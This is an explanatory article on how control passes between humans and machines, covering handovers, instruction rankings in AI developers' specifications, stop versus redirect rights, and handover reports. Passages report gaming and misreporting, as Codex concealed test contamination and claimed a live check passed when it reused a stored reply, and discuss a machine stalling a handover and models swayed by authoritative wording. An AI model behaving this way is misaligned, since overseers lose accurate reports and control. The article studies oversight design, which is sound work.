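Responsibility for the speed passed to the pilots as a side effect of something else they did, without anyone offering or accepting it. The cockpit display showed "HOLD", but the system didn't require anyone to confirm it. These pilots had been aboard throughout, and someone who had just arrived would have even less reason to know which mode was active.

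A louder warning may not be enough. Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021), in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, signalled each switch of control mode with an alarm, a synthetic voice naming the new mode and a message on the screen. Twenty people each drove five runs, half with a robot that could switch modes by itself and half with one that couldn't. Trust and understanding grew over the runs in the group whose robot could switch, but a person who has just arrived hasn't had that practice.

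A pilot handing over the controls says so aloud and waits for the other pilot to confirm. A machine could ask an arriving person to confirm each job being handed over, such as steering or cabin pressure, and keep doing that job until they do. The same applies to AI agents. If a user set an agent to carry out commands without asking, and returns in the morning thinking that it only makes suggestions, the agent might delete files when the user casually says "we could delete the old files".

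### Safe stopping points

Even when the human and the machine agree on who should have control, they can pass it at a bad moment. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin point out that switching control while an operator is reversing a robot out of a tight corner could cause a collision. The new controller would take over a moving robot without knowing which way it was meant to turn.

Control should therefore pass at a safe stopping point, where nothing is half done and the situation will stay stable for longer than the newcomer needs to understand it. For example, a robot might be standing still, clear of obstacles, or an agent moving customer records might have finished one batch and not started the next. In the worked example, there is no safe stopping point while the fault costs 1 a minute, but there is a reasonable one after the machine has slowed it.

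Designers have to build such stopping points into the work. If an agent moves a million records in a single operation that takes six hours, a person who arrives in the second hour must either wait at least four hours or interrupt it. If the agent moves a thousand records at a time, the next stopping point is at most about 20 seconds away. A record of which batches are complete lets the newcomer continue with the rest.

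When the machine knows about an arrival in advance, it can plan to reach a stopping point in time. Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, propose something similar for self-driving cars. Planning software would look ahead for situations the car can't handle reliably, and either find a way round them or give the driver early notice. The car could take over if the driver didn't respond. The paper describes a planned study of whether early requests and explanations help drivers more than a simple beep, but gives no results.

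None of these experiments tested what a machine should do when the person doesn't want to wait, so any rule is a matter of judgement. A machine that keeps control until it considers the moment safe could be wrong about the danger, and the person may have stepped in because the machine is failing. But a machine that gives up control instantly may drop a load or leave a database half changed.

Letting authority and physical control pass at different times removes much of the difficulty. The person gets the right to decide immediately, and the machine starts nothing new. It then briefly reports what it is doing, what would happen if it stopped now, and how soon it could stop safely, for example: "Moving batch 412. Stopping now would leave 300 records in neither database. Safe to stop in 12 seconds." The person can accept the delay or repeat the order. If a person with the necessary rank repeats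 it, the machine should give up control and record what it left unfinished.

A few functions may need an exception, such as keeping a drone in the air or a crane's load off the ground until the new controller has taken over. Designers should list these exceptions beforehand, because a machine that can add new ones during a handover can always use one to keep control. They should also limit the total delay, and repeating an order shouldn't reset that limit. Otherwise the machine could keep delaying a handover a few minutes at a time, as Friday did with that meeting.

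## Whose instructions count when several people arrive

A rule that a machine must defer to humans is enough only while the humans agree. The person who set the task, the person now in the room and the organisation responsible for the result may want three different things. The office worker who compared an agent to an intern taking instructions from nine people had already run into this problem.

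Mirsky and colleagues point out that people can interact with an agent as supervisors, operators, peers or bystanders. A person's role affects what they are accountable for, what they can see of the work, and whether they are involved in it. An agent can't infer any of this from an instruction like "stop that".

### Command on the space station

Space agencies have had to rank people who are in different places and know different things. Under NASA's code of conduct for International Space Station crews, which is part of US federal regulations, the head of mission control, called the flight director, directs the mission. The station commander has authority over the rest of the crew in orbit but works under the flight director. The Multilateral Crew Operations Panel, a body of the station's partner agencies, decides before the flight who takes over if the commander can't continue.

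The commander may change the crew's daily routine without asking, but only to deal with a contingency, protect people or equipment, or carry out critical flight operations. Otherwise the commander runs the mission as directed and keeps the flight director fully informed. The flight rules cover much of the rest, recording decisions people make before the mission to reduce debate during it.

Losing contact with the ground doesn't give a crew more authority. In February 2013, a software update cut the International Space Station off from Houston for almost three hours. Controllers reached the crew through Russian ground stations as the station passed over them, and told the astronauts how to connect a backup computer. The crew had to manage alone between passes, but nobody had to work out afterwards who was in charge.

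A long communication delay strains this arrangement more than a short loss of contact does. When Mars is far from Earth, a question and its answer can take more than 40 minutes, so a flight director can't run operations there in real time. The commander's exception for urgent matters would then cover much of the ordinary work. Ground controllers could still set goals and limits, but NASA has not settled how to divide the remaining decisions.

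### How AI developers rank instructions

AI companies have written rankings of their own. OpenAI's is in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. *Model specification (artificial intelligence)* lists five levels of authority:

- root, for fundamental rules that nobody can override;
- system, for rules that OpenAI sets through system messages;
- developer, for instructions from businesses that build on the model;
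- user, for the person giving the model work;
- guideline, for defaults that the context can override.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Under it, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one and found this order fundamentally unchanged. The company doesn't want a model to override everyone's instructions for the good of the world. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's own aim and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously".

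Under a new section on oversight, the model should support correction and shutdown, make its actions easy to follow and report any disagreement with a decision. OpenAI trains its models towards the Spec, but *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes the company's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

Anthropic trains Claude using a constitution it published in January 2026. The constitution lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, but this is "not a strict hierarchy", because users keep some protections that an operator can't remove. When there are several users, an operator can, for example, put one in charge of a project's design and another in charge of its resources. Claude should then treat each as having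 authority only over their own part.

Microsoft's document is newer and still a draft. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document, released on 14 September 2026, that is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, presented it as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The draft places human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) notes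 that the draft applies to Microsoft's own models but not to the other companies' models that Microsoft hosts.

### One night's work and three instructions

Suppose a manager asks an agent one evening to check a year of supplier invoices for overcharging. The next morning a colleague tells the agent to stop, and then a third person tells it to delete the results.

If all three type into the same conversation, they all rank as users under OpenAI's levels, whatever their job titles. When messages at the same level conflicted, versions of the Spec from 2025 favoured the later one. Applied literally, that rule would let whoever spoke last decide, and the results would be gone by 9:05.

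Other parts of the Spec support the opposite conclusion. OpenAI wants its models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as the letter, and to check when they expect the person might not endorse a request on reflection. But the October revision moved the rule on controlling side effects from root level to user level, and a user can explicitly override a user-level rule. Mowshowitz regretted the change, although Claude Opus had told Mowshowitz that it made no practical difference. The agent may not excuse the deletion by guessing that the situation is a test, because another rule, still at root level, requires it to treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise.

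The route a message takes can matter more than who sent it. If the third person types the request into the chat, it is an instruction from a user, but if the agent reads the same request in an email while working, it counts as tool output, which has no authority by default.

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude would most likely stop, keep the results and ask the manager. Anthropic wants Claude to be especially cautious before destructive actions and to check consequential approvals against whatever else it knows. If the operator has specified which user decides what, Claude can settle the matter sooner.

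Microsoft's order of priorities easily settles the colleague's request to stop, since stopping only leaves the task unfinished. It helps less at nine o'clock, when a manager wants the results and somebody else wants them gone. Putting human control first isn't enough to decide whom the AI should obey, because a human stays in control either way.

The answer can also depend on a fact that none of the three messages contains. Perhaps the third person is the company's data protection officer, and the invoices include bank details that the company has no right to keep. The officer may be junior to the manager but still have more authority on this point. Dividing authority by subject, rather than ranking people by seniority, would give the right answer here. But anybody can type "I'm the data protection officer", so the company's login system should establish who is speaking before the agent weighs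 the claim.

A developer-level instruction such as "Only the person who started a job, or the data protection officer, may delete its output" could have prevented most of the trouble. In OpenAI's scheme, it ranks above instructions from all three users, and an operator could give Claude the same rule.

### Stopping and redirecting

The colleague and the third person are asking for different kinds of power. A right to stop the agent covers only halting its current work, while a right to redirect it includes choosing what it does next. Deleting the results is a new task, so it requires the right to redirect, even though it may sound like a stronger form of "stop".

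Many workplaces already separate the right to stop a machine from the right to direct it. For example, anyone on an escalator may press the emergency button, but pressing it doesn't entitle them to decide which way the escalator runs afterwards.

Some invented numbers show why. Say a needless stop costs two hours before the manager restarts the job, while a faulty run that nobody stops costs 14 hours of cleaning up. If *p* is the chance that the person who intervenes is right, stopping is worthwhile when

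14*p* > 2(1 − *p*)

or when *p* is above 12.5 percent. Now say a needless deletion costs 14 hours to redo the work, and a justified one saves somebody an hour of sorting through bad results. Deleting is worthwhile only when *p* is above about 93 percent. A colleague who is right one time in five should therefore be able to stop the agent, but shouldn't be able to delete anything.

The gap depends on how easily people can undo the action. If the agent moves the results to a locked folder, a mistake takes perhaps an hour to reverse, and the threshold falls to 50 percent. The move also addresses much of the data protection officer's concern, since nobody can open the files while the manager and the officer sort it out.

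Another reason to limit who can redirect an agent is that it often holds standing permissions that a newcomer lacks. Anyone who can give it new tasks can use those permissions through it, and could have it read a payroll file that they can't open themselves. Someone who can only stop the agent doesn't gain any access.

Giving many people the right to stop an agent has drawbacks too. Someone who halts every version of a job except the one they like is steering it without ever saying what to do. So a stop should hold only until somebody with authority over the task decides what happens next, and the agent should record who stopped it and why. The right should also be limited to a particular job. A colleague who doubts the invoice check has no reason to halt every agent in the company. Nobody should be able to halt a ship's life support on a hunch.

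Only someone with the right to redirect the AI should be able to restart a stopped job. If a passer-by could restart it ten minutes after the colleague stopped it, the stop would achieve little.

### How well models keep to a ranking

OpenAI has tested how often its models comply with the Model Spec. OpenAI reports these overall rates:

| Model | Compliance with the Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
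| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The models from GPT-5 onwards score higher than the earlier ones, but scores don't rise steadily among the later models, and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored two points below GPT-5 Thinking. All the models tested are older than the October revision and the GPT-6 models. The test also covers everything in the Spec, including tone and personality, so a model that scores 87 percent overall could do much better or much worse on conflicting instructions.

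Two academic studies from 2025 tested such conflicts. *IHEval*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues, has 3,538 examples in which instructions from different levels either agree or clash. Every model did much worse when they clashed, and the best open model resolved only 48 percent of the conflicts correctly. In *Control Illusion*, Geng and colleagues gave six models pairs of incompatible instructions, often about something as simple as format. Marking one as a system message and the other as a user message did not reliably determine which one the models followed. Wording that appealed to authority, expertise or consensus had more influence.

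These results are old for this field, and newer models have probably improved. The finding about wording is still the one to retest first, because it bears on the third person at nine o'clock. An agent with that weakness might delete the results for a stranger who sounds like a director, or refuse a real director who sounds unsure. Neither benchmark included several users of equal rank in one conversation, which is usual when people arrive at an office in the morning.

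Mowshowitz also complains that in many of the new examples in the Spec, several principles support the same answer. Such examples don't teach a model what to do when the principles conflict.

### Strict rank, or room to question an order

One reason for strict rank is that it makes an agent harder to manipulate. If a good argument can persuade the agent to set an order aside, people will bring it arguments, and some of them will be lying. A fixed ranking gives liars less opportunity and lets everyone predict what the agent will do. OpenAI also worries that a model which privately decides what somebody "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". It wants the model to warn people about a bad decision and then let them make it.

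Rank also helps determine who is responsible. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that the principal must answer for what an agent does, even without being at fault, because the principal had the chance to take precautions. That standard is hard on the manager with the invoices, who was asleep, and it would be harder still if anyone walking past could have changed the agent's instructions.

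But an agent can obey every order and still miss the point of the work. Baum and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that brakes, merges and gives way correctly but ignores its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. An agent that deletes the invoice results on request may make the same mistake if the manager needs them for a meeting at noon. A human assistant would know about the meeting, or at least know that managers don't usually order a night's work just to throw it away. People learn such things through training and conversation. Baum and colleagues think an agent can't be relied on to learn them this way, so they want the principal to write them down in advance, along with the conditions under which the agent must call a human. The principal then reviews what happened and revises the rules for the next run.

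Nobody can write instructions that cover every visitor, so the agent needs some freedom to ask questions. How much asking helps depends on what people disagree about. Mirsky and colleagues separate disputes over facts, which call for inquiry, from competing proposals, which call for deliberation, and conflicting interests, which may need negotiation. If the third person wants the results deleted because they are wrong, the agent can show how it checked them. If the dispute is over whether the company should challenge this supplier at all, the invoices can't settle it, and the agent should ask somebody with authority over both people. That only helps if whoever it asks has the time and background to decide.

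Questioning an order is also different from refusing it, and the right time to object depends on the order. When somebody tells the agent to stop, it should stop first and object afterwards, since an agent that keeps working while it argues has in effect refused. When the order is to delete files, the agent should object before acting. It can lock the files and ask the manager one question, which takes a few minutes. If the manager confirms the deletion, the agent should carry it out, even if it still thinks the results were good.

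## How a returning human catches up on work done unobserved

The manager who has to confirm that deletion has the authority to decide, but slept through the night's work and may not know what the files contain. The manager can take over in a second but needs much longer to understand what the agent did. Until then, the manager can only guess or approve whatever the agent suggests.

### What an operator keeps in mind

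In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a person had to take over when something went wrong. Bainbridge argued that a more advanced control system may depend more on its operator, because designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, including emergencies. Emergencies demand more skill than ordinary running, but the operator gets less practice once the process is automated.

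Operators also lose their short-term memory of the process, which Bainbridge called working storage. It consists mostly of predictions and decisions they have already worked out, such as that a tank will be full by four o'clock, rather than raw readings. This memory takes time to build up, so in plants run by hand, operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over an automated plant in a hurry has to act on very little information.

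Current readings can also mislead, because automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it can no longer do so. An arriving astronaut might find the cabin pressure normal only because the software has been feeding in twice the usual amount of gas to make up for a leak. A newcomer therefore needs to know what the machine is doing to keep the readings normal.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested how people cope when automation fails. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions, and had different amounts of control over it. Poorer situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the system failed. How much awareness participants lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely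 cause of this loss was a shift from actively working things out to passively taking in information.

One remedy is to keep people involved through intermediate levels of automation, which *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored in an experiment. That doesn't help someone who was asleep or on the surface of Mars. The people in the 1995 experiment were present throughout, so its findings apply to a returning human only by analogy. A returning person starts with less information, but knows that some is missing and may have time to look for it.

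Watching an AI agent work may not help much either. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten often watched the agent work, but participants mostly found the record of its reasoning illegible. One regularly missed the end of a run while waiting for it.

### How long catching up takes

The 12 researchers and engineers whom Suh and colleagues interviewed for their October 2026 paper estimated how long their agents usually ran and how long it then took to understand the results. Grouped by length of run, their answers were:

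| Typical run | Time to make sense of it | People |
|---|---|---|
| 5–30 minutes | 30 minutes–1 hour | 1 |
| Up to 4 hours | 30 minutes–3 hours | 5 |
| Up to 8 hours | 30 minutes to more than 2 hours | 4 |
| Up to 19 hours or more | More than 2 hours | 2 |

These are estimates from a small group, but they suggest that short runs aren't necessarily quick to review. The person with the shortest runs spent longer understanding them than the agent spent working. The two people with the longest runs reported only "2+" hours, which could mean that long runs take proportionately less time to understand, or that these two left more unread.

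Researchers who had a written plan still had to catch up on what the agent had done, because the plan left open which directions to pursue and how to settle ambiguities. One researcher described the agent's silent choices as forks in the road where the right turn was a matter of taste. Another found that a single wrong "if" statement had invalidated a whole experiment. Several built their own aids, such as a table with a row for each brain area and the verdict on each hypothesis in the cells.

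All 12 also said they gave an agent more work when they could see that its decisions were relevant and productive. When an agent set out the options with reasons, one researcher took its first recommendation 80 percent of the time, which may be because the recommendations were good or because they were easy to accept.

### A clearer record of the same run

Suh and colleagues then built Atlas, a workspace that draws a run as a tree. The research goal is at the root, and the branches show what the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out. Atlas can show the papers, experiments and findings in six layouts, including a table, a timeline and a graph of which result supports which hypothesis.

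In a test of the Atlas workspace, 14 researchers each supplied two research goals. An agent worked alone on each goal, for 84 minutes on average, and produced about 170 items per run. Each researcher then reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in an ordinary workspace with a chat window and a document viewer, spending about 20 minutes on each. By design, both workspaces offered the full transcript and every output.

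Participants gave Atlas a median rating of 6.0 for showing what the agent had decided and why, compared with 3.8 for the ordinary workspace. For help making sense of the outputs, they rated Atlas 6.0 and the ordinary workspace 4.0. Reported workload was 8.8 on a 20-point scale with Atlas, compared with 12.0 with the ordinary workspace. The ordinary transcript also listed the directions the agent had dropped, but participants struggled to find them there. Eight participants treated the dropped directions in Atlas as a list of things to try next.

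All these outcomes were self-reported. Nobody counted how many of the agent's errors people found, or checked whether they made better decisions afterwards. The two runs each person reviewed also covered different topics. Some participants found the workspaces equally useful for judging whether findings contradicted one another or answered the research question. Three preferred the ordinary workspace for keeping their place, though two of them said this was because they were still learning Atlas.

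### Choices the agent didn't mention

A clear record still leaves the reader to spot which choices matter. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether AI models could do this for people. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, contains 300 software examples in three equal sets:

- **SpecGAP** removes requirements from a program's description, usually four or five. The model has to find the important behaviours that the description no longer mentions.
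- **SilentSwap** plants five changes in each program that contradict its description but pass its existing tests.
- **FeedbackTrace** uses real sessions in which a user later objected to something a coding agent had done. The model sees only what came before the objection, and has to identify the decision behind it.

FeedbackTrace comes closest to the situation of a returning person. Given the raw record, the eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34 to 55 percent of sessions. Longer records were harder. Three of the models together averaged 67 percent on the shortest third of sessions and 42 percent on the longest.

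Sun and colleagues also had an ordinary program sort the record before a model read it. The program grouped each request with the actions and responses that followed, and kept links to the original text. This raised the range to 37–61 percent.

The models ran with their reasoning switched off or set low, so they might do better with more reasoning. But FeedbackTrace includes only decisions that a user noticed and objected to, and those that nobody noticed may be harder to find. The benchmark also doesn't measure how often agents make such decisions, because the researchers selected or planted every one.

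### What hospitals and field geologists do

The evidence about handovers is stronger in hospitals, because doctors hand over patients at every change of shift and researchers can count the errors that follow. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports a trial of the I-PASS handover method among doctors in training at nine hospitals. I-PASS stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the doctor taking over repeats the main points.

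The researchers reviewed 10,740 admissions before and after the hospitals adopted the method.

| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm from care | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm from care that was not preventable | 3.0 | 2.8 |

The first two rates fell significantly and the third did not, as one would expect if better handovers made the difference. The spoken handover still took about two and a half minutes per patient. But the trial had no separate group of hospitals without the method, and errors fell significantly at only six of the nine sites. The programme also included workshops, observation and feedback, so the trial can't show how much the five-part structure achieved by itself. A later study extended I-PASS to adult patients and other kinds of hospital, and the headline of Boston Children's Hospital's *I-PASS this patient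 to you* says adverse events fell by almost half.

This evidence applies to AI agents only by analogy. A doctor going off duty has examined the patient and has the same training as the doctor taking over, whereas an agent may have lost part of its record through compaction and may not recognise which gaps would worry a specialist.

NASA has tested passing knowledge from robots to astronauts. A robot sent ahead can collect detail that instruments in orbit can't. SpaceRef's *Robotic Reconnaissance May Improve Human Exploration of the Moon* gives the example of Shorty crater, where scouting could have given an Apollo crew much more time to work. GPS Daily's *NASA Ames Robots Explore Lava Flow In Simulated Lunar Mission* reports that NASA planned to have two K10 robots survey a lava flow in Arizona with cameras and laser scanners in June 2009, before a simulated astronaut mission in August.

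People drove the robots by remote control from NASA's Ames Research Center, so the tests had no solo phase. *Assessment of Robotic Recon for Human Exploration of the Moon* (Fong, Abercromby and colleagues, 2010) describes how planners used the robotic data to revise the crew's routes. Two-person crews then drove both the original and the revised routes. Researchers could still use this design to compare handover reports for AI agents, by giving people different reports on the same run and seeing what they do next. This would measure how the reports affect people's actions, which the ratings of Atlas couldn't.

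### A handover report

A person returning to a machine that has worked alone needs a report with seven entries. Several, such as the summary, the remaining tasks and what might go wrong, resemble parts of I-PASS. The report also lists the choices made and rejected, because Suh and colleagues' interviewees had trouble reconstructing them. Machines that act without asking also need to report any actions that can't be undone.

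Suppose the agent checking a year of supplier invoices reports to its manager at nine in the morning. The details here are invented.

| Entry | Report |
|---|---|
| Goal | Check 12 months of supplier invoices for overcharging. The manager set this at 18:10 yesterday and has not changed it. |
| Present state | Checked 3,980 of 4,200 invoices. Found 61 apparent overcharges, worth £18,400. |
| Irreversible actions | Emailed two suppliers at 02:10 to request missing price lists. |
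| Choices made and rejected | Ignored differences below 2 percent as rounding. Rejected a limit of zero because it flagged 1,900 invoices. |
| Open risks | 220 scanned invoices are unreadable. One supplier's price list may be out of date, and £11,000 of the total depends on it. |
| Jobs still running | A second agent is matching delivery notes and should finish at 10:30. The manager can stop it from the jobs page. |
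| Next decision and deadline | Whether to dispute the £11,000. The contract allows this until 17:00 today. If nobody decides, the agent will send nothing. |

The manager can now see that one price list matters more than most of the 61 invoices, and has eight hours to check it. If the deadline were ten minutes away, the last entry should come first. Each entry should also link to its evidence, so the manager can open the price list without searching the transcript.

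The manager should then tell the agent what they have understood, as the receiving doctor does in I-PASS. They might say, "Nothing goes to that supplier until I've seen the current prices." Ticking a box marked "I have read this" would be a poor substitute. Bainbridge noted that plants made operators keep logs to hold their attention, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

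A report can't list every choice. Runs in the Atlas study averaged 22 postponed and 6 rejected directions in less than an hour and a half of work. At a minute each, those alone would take almost half an hour to read. Someone has to select the important ones, and if the agent does, the report reflects the agent's view of what matters.

### What the agent doesn't know to report

The main weakness of such a report is that an agent can't describe a mistake it hasn't noticed. Six people from the Atlas study later used the workspace for about a week. One of them thought from a chat summary that an experiment had succeeded, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to get the intended dataset.

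Sun and colleagues adapted five real problems into research tasks for Codex. In one, Codex compared ways of training a classifier and chose the one that scored 90 out of 120, against 86 for the baseline. It reported the improvement but not that 8 of the 80 extra training examples came from altered copies of the test material. In another, it reported that a live connection to a service had passed its checks, when the program had only reused a stored reply. An "open risks" entry would have revealed these problems only if Codex had looked for them.

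Codex then repeated each task with a review procedure that made it inspect the evidence before reporting. It identified and disclosed the central problem in all five tasks, and in the first it also went back to the baseline. In one task, Codex had also mentioned its assumption without the procedure, but only after acting on it. Codex did each task only once with the procedure and once without it, so the cases illustrate the method but don't show how often it works.

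A separate model can also read the record, but it will raise false alarms. Sun and colleagues gave three models 100 real sessions, half of which contained a decision the user should hear about.

| Model | Flagged when it should: raw record / sorted record | Flagged when it shouldn't: raw record / sorted record |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% / 94% | 88% / 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% / 58% | 40% / 30% |
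| GLM-5.3 | 46% / 54% | 36% / 16% |

Suppose 10 out of 100 sessions contain such a decision. With the sorted record, GLM-5.3 would flag about 5 of those 10 and 14 of the other 90, so a manager who read all 19 flagged sessions would still miss about 5 that contain one. GPT-5.6 Luna would miss fewer than one on average, but it would flag about 85 sessions, so the manager would still have to read most of the 100.

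Sorting the record better won't solve all of this. In every failure that Sun and colleagues examined on FeedbackTrace, the model was shown the relevant events but misjudged what mattered.

Some entries don't need a model's judgement. The harness runs every command, so an ordinary program can list the emails sent, files deleted and jobs started. The agent can write the entries that need explanation, and it should record choices as it makes them, because a later summary may omit them. A reviewer can then compare the agent's entries with the program's list to look for contradictions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) similarly proposes checking an agent's summaries against the raw log of its actions.

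When people are nearby, another option is to show them the agent's decisions earlier. Pu and colleagues tested a side panel that shows these decisions during waits of a few minutes. It helped the 16 participants notice gaps in their own instructions but also increased their mental workload. Someone returning after a week would face many more decisions at once.

### When overseers lose the skill to check

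Even when a report is accurate, the reader needs to be able to tell when something is wrong. The researcher with the faulty "if" statement caught the error only because, as an expert in the field, they found the result suspicious. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which revisits Bainbridge's paper, similarly argues that unskilled monitors wouldn't know what they were looking at or what to look for.

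Mitchell and colleagues argue that using agents weakens this skill, writing in August 2026 that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate a task practise it less. They also adopt shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. The damage could spread through training, because developers who treat a tired user's quick approval as a sign of success may train agents to write confident reports that are easy to skim.

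Mitchell and colleagues draw on many studies of automation and AI use but ran no new experiment. Some of their evidence comes from quite different activities, such as writing essays with a language model. They present the training loop only as a possibility. The concern about skill loss is well supported, but no one has measured how quickly it affects people who return to check an agent's work.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. That makes the new job harder, but people may still be able to learn it. Bainbridge's worry about the next generation is harder to answer. Many of the people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand and still relied on those skills. Their successors would never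 get the chance to learn them, and the same could happen to programmers who have only ever reviewed an agent's code.

The obvious remedy is practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or training them on a simulator if that was impractical. Mitchell and colleagues want overseers to do the underlying task regularly without AI. This practice would take up some of the time that an organisation's agents save. Bainbridge thought the most reliable systems might need the most operator training, because their operators so rarely had to step in.

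Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. An overseer who misses one could be given a break or more training. But Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Organisations could reduce that risk by planting errors only in practice reports and telling overseers beforehand. However, people who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual.

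## How much initiative the machine should keep

Once a returning person understands what the machine has done, they still have to decide how much it may do from now on without being asked. The machine could err by continuing to decide everything, as it did when nobody was there, or by waiting for orders it doesn't need.

Suppose a crew returns to a ship in Mars orbit. If the software still has its robots move supplies to suit its own plan, an astronaut may find that a tool kit is no longer where it was an hour ago. If the software stops balancing the batteries because it now waits for orders, the crew may not find out until the lights dim. Asking permission for each adjustment would prevent that, but the crew would spend their first day answering requests.

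### Acting, asking or staying silent

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a rule for such choices, drawn from LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and helped arrange meetings. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to check their calendar or make an appointment. Based on that estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the details.

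The rule is to act only when acting has a higher expected value for the user than not acting. The user may or may not want the action, and the program may or may not take it, so there are four outcomes to value. Two differences between them decide the matter:

- *B* is the benefit of taking a wanted action, compared with doing nothing.
- *L* is the loss from taking an unwanted action, compared with doing nothing.

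If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, acting is better when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*L*. The program should therefore act when *p* is above the threshold

*p*\* = *L* ÷ (*B* + *L*)

In a made-up example, a ship's software must decide whether to cut power to a module that seems unneeded. With no crew aboard, cutting the power gains 4 if it is the right decision and loses 6 if it is wrong, so the software should act only if the probability of being right is above 6 ÷ (4 + 6), or 0.6. With a crew aboard, a wrong decision could leave somebody in the dark halfway through a repair. If that raises the loss to 16, the threshold becomes 16 ÷ (4 + 16), or 0.8. On the same evidence, with a 70 percent probability of being right, the software should cut the power before the crew arrives but not afterward.

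The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to benefit, so it would stay the same if the crew's presence increased the benefit of a right decision in the same proportion as the loss from a wrong one.

With a crew present, the software can also ask before acting. Let *c* be the harm from interrupting someone with a question, and assume the answer is immediate and correct. The software then acts only if the answer is yes, so asking has an expected value of *pB* − *c*. Asking is better than doing nothing when *p* is above *c* ÷ *B*, and better than acting at once when *p* is below 1 − *c* ÷ *L*.

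| Situation | Loss if wrong | Cost of asking | Do nothing below | Ask between | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship empty, nobody to ask | 6 | – | 60% | – | 60% |
| Crew aboard, software can't ask | 16 | – | 80% | – | 80% |
| Crew aboard and free to answer | 16 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 12.5% and 97% | 97% |
| Crew aboard but busy | 16 | 3 | 75% | 75% and 81% | 81% |

At 70 percent confidence with a crew aboard, cutting the power is worth −2 on average, doing nothing is worth 0, and asking the crew is worth 2.3 if the interruption sets them back by 0.5. When interruptions are this minor, asking replaces most of the decisions the software would otherwise make alone, both to cut the power and to do nothing. When the crew is busy, asking is hardly ever worthwhile, and it never is if the interruption sets them back by more than 3.2. Ten interruptions of 0.5 each set the crew back by 5, more than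 the 4 they gain from one correct power cut.

LookOut could also do less. If it couldn't identify the day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz preferred a small, correct step to a larger one that the user might have to undo. If the user didn't answer a question from LookOut, it apologised and disappeared after a delay that depended on how likely the user was to want help.

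The rule's weak point is its estimate of *p*. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2026) argues that an agent can be confident only about possibilities it already represents, so low uncertainty may just mean that its model of the task is incomplete. The ship's software might use months of records and the published schedule to estimate a 97 percent chance that nobody needs the module. But if an astronaut has just decided to dry a damp spacesuit there, that estimate is worthless. New arrivals are especially likely to have plans the machine doesn't know about. Until it has learned them, it should act less readily than the formula suggests.

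### Autonomy without coordination

Horvitz's rule considers one action at a time, but people and machines that share a workplace also have to fit their actions together. In the block-sorting experiment by Johnson and colleagues, an error-free agent kept getting in its partner's way. As the agent's autonomy rose, it spent less time idle, yet the pair visited about as many rooms and delivered about as many blocks as before. For 83 percent of the students, the setting with the most autonomy was not the fastest.

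The experimenters deliberately left out almost all coordination, so the agent never said which room it was heading for or which colour it had chosen. The students who preferred less autonomy gave reasons such as being able to anticipate the agent. The experiment shows that autonomy can hurt when coordination is missing, but nobody tested whether a fully autonomous agent would still be a nuisance if it announced its next move.

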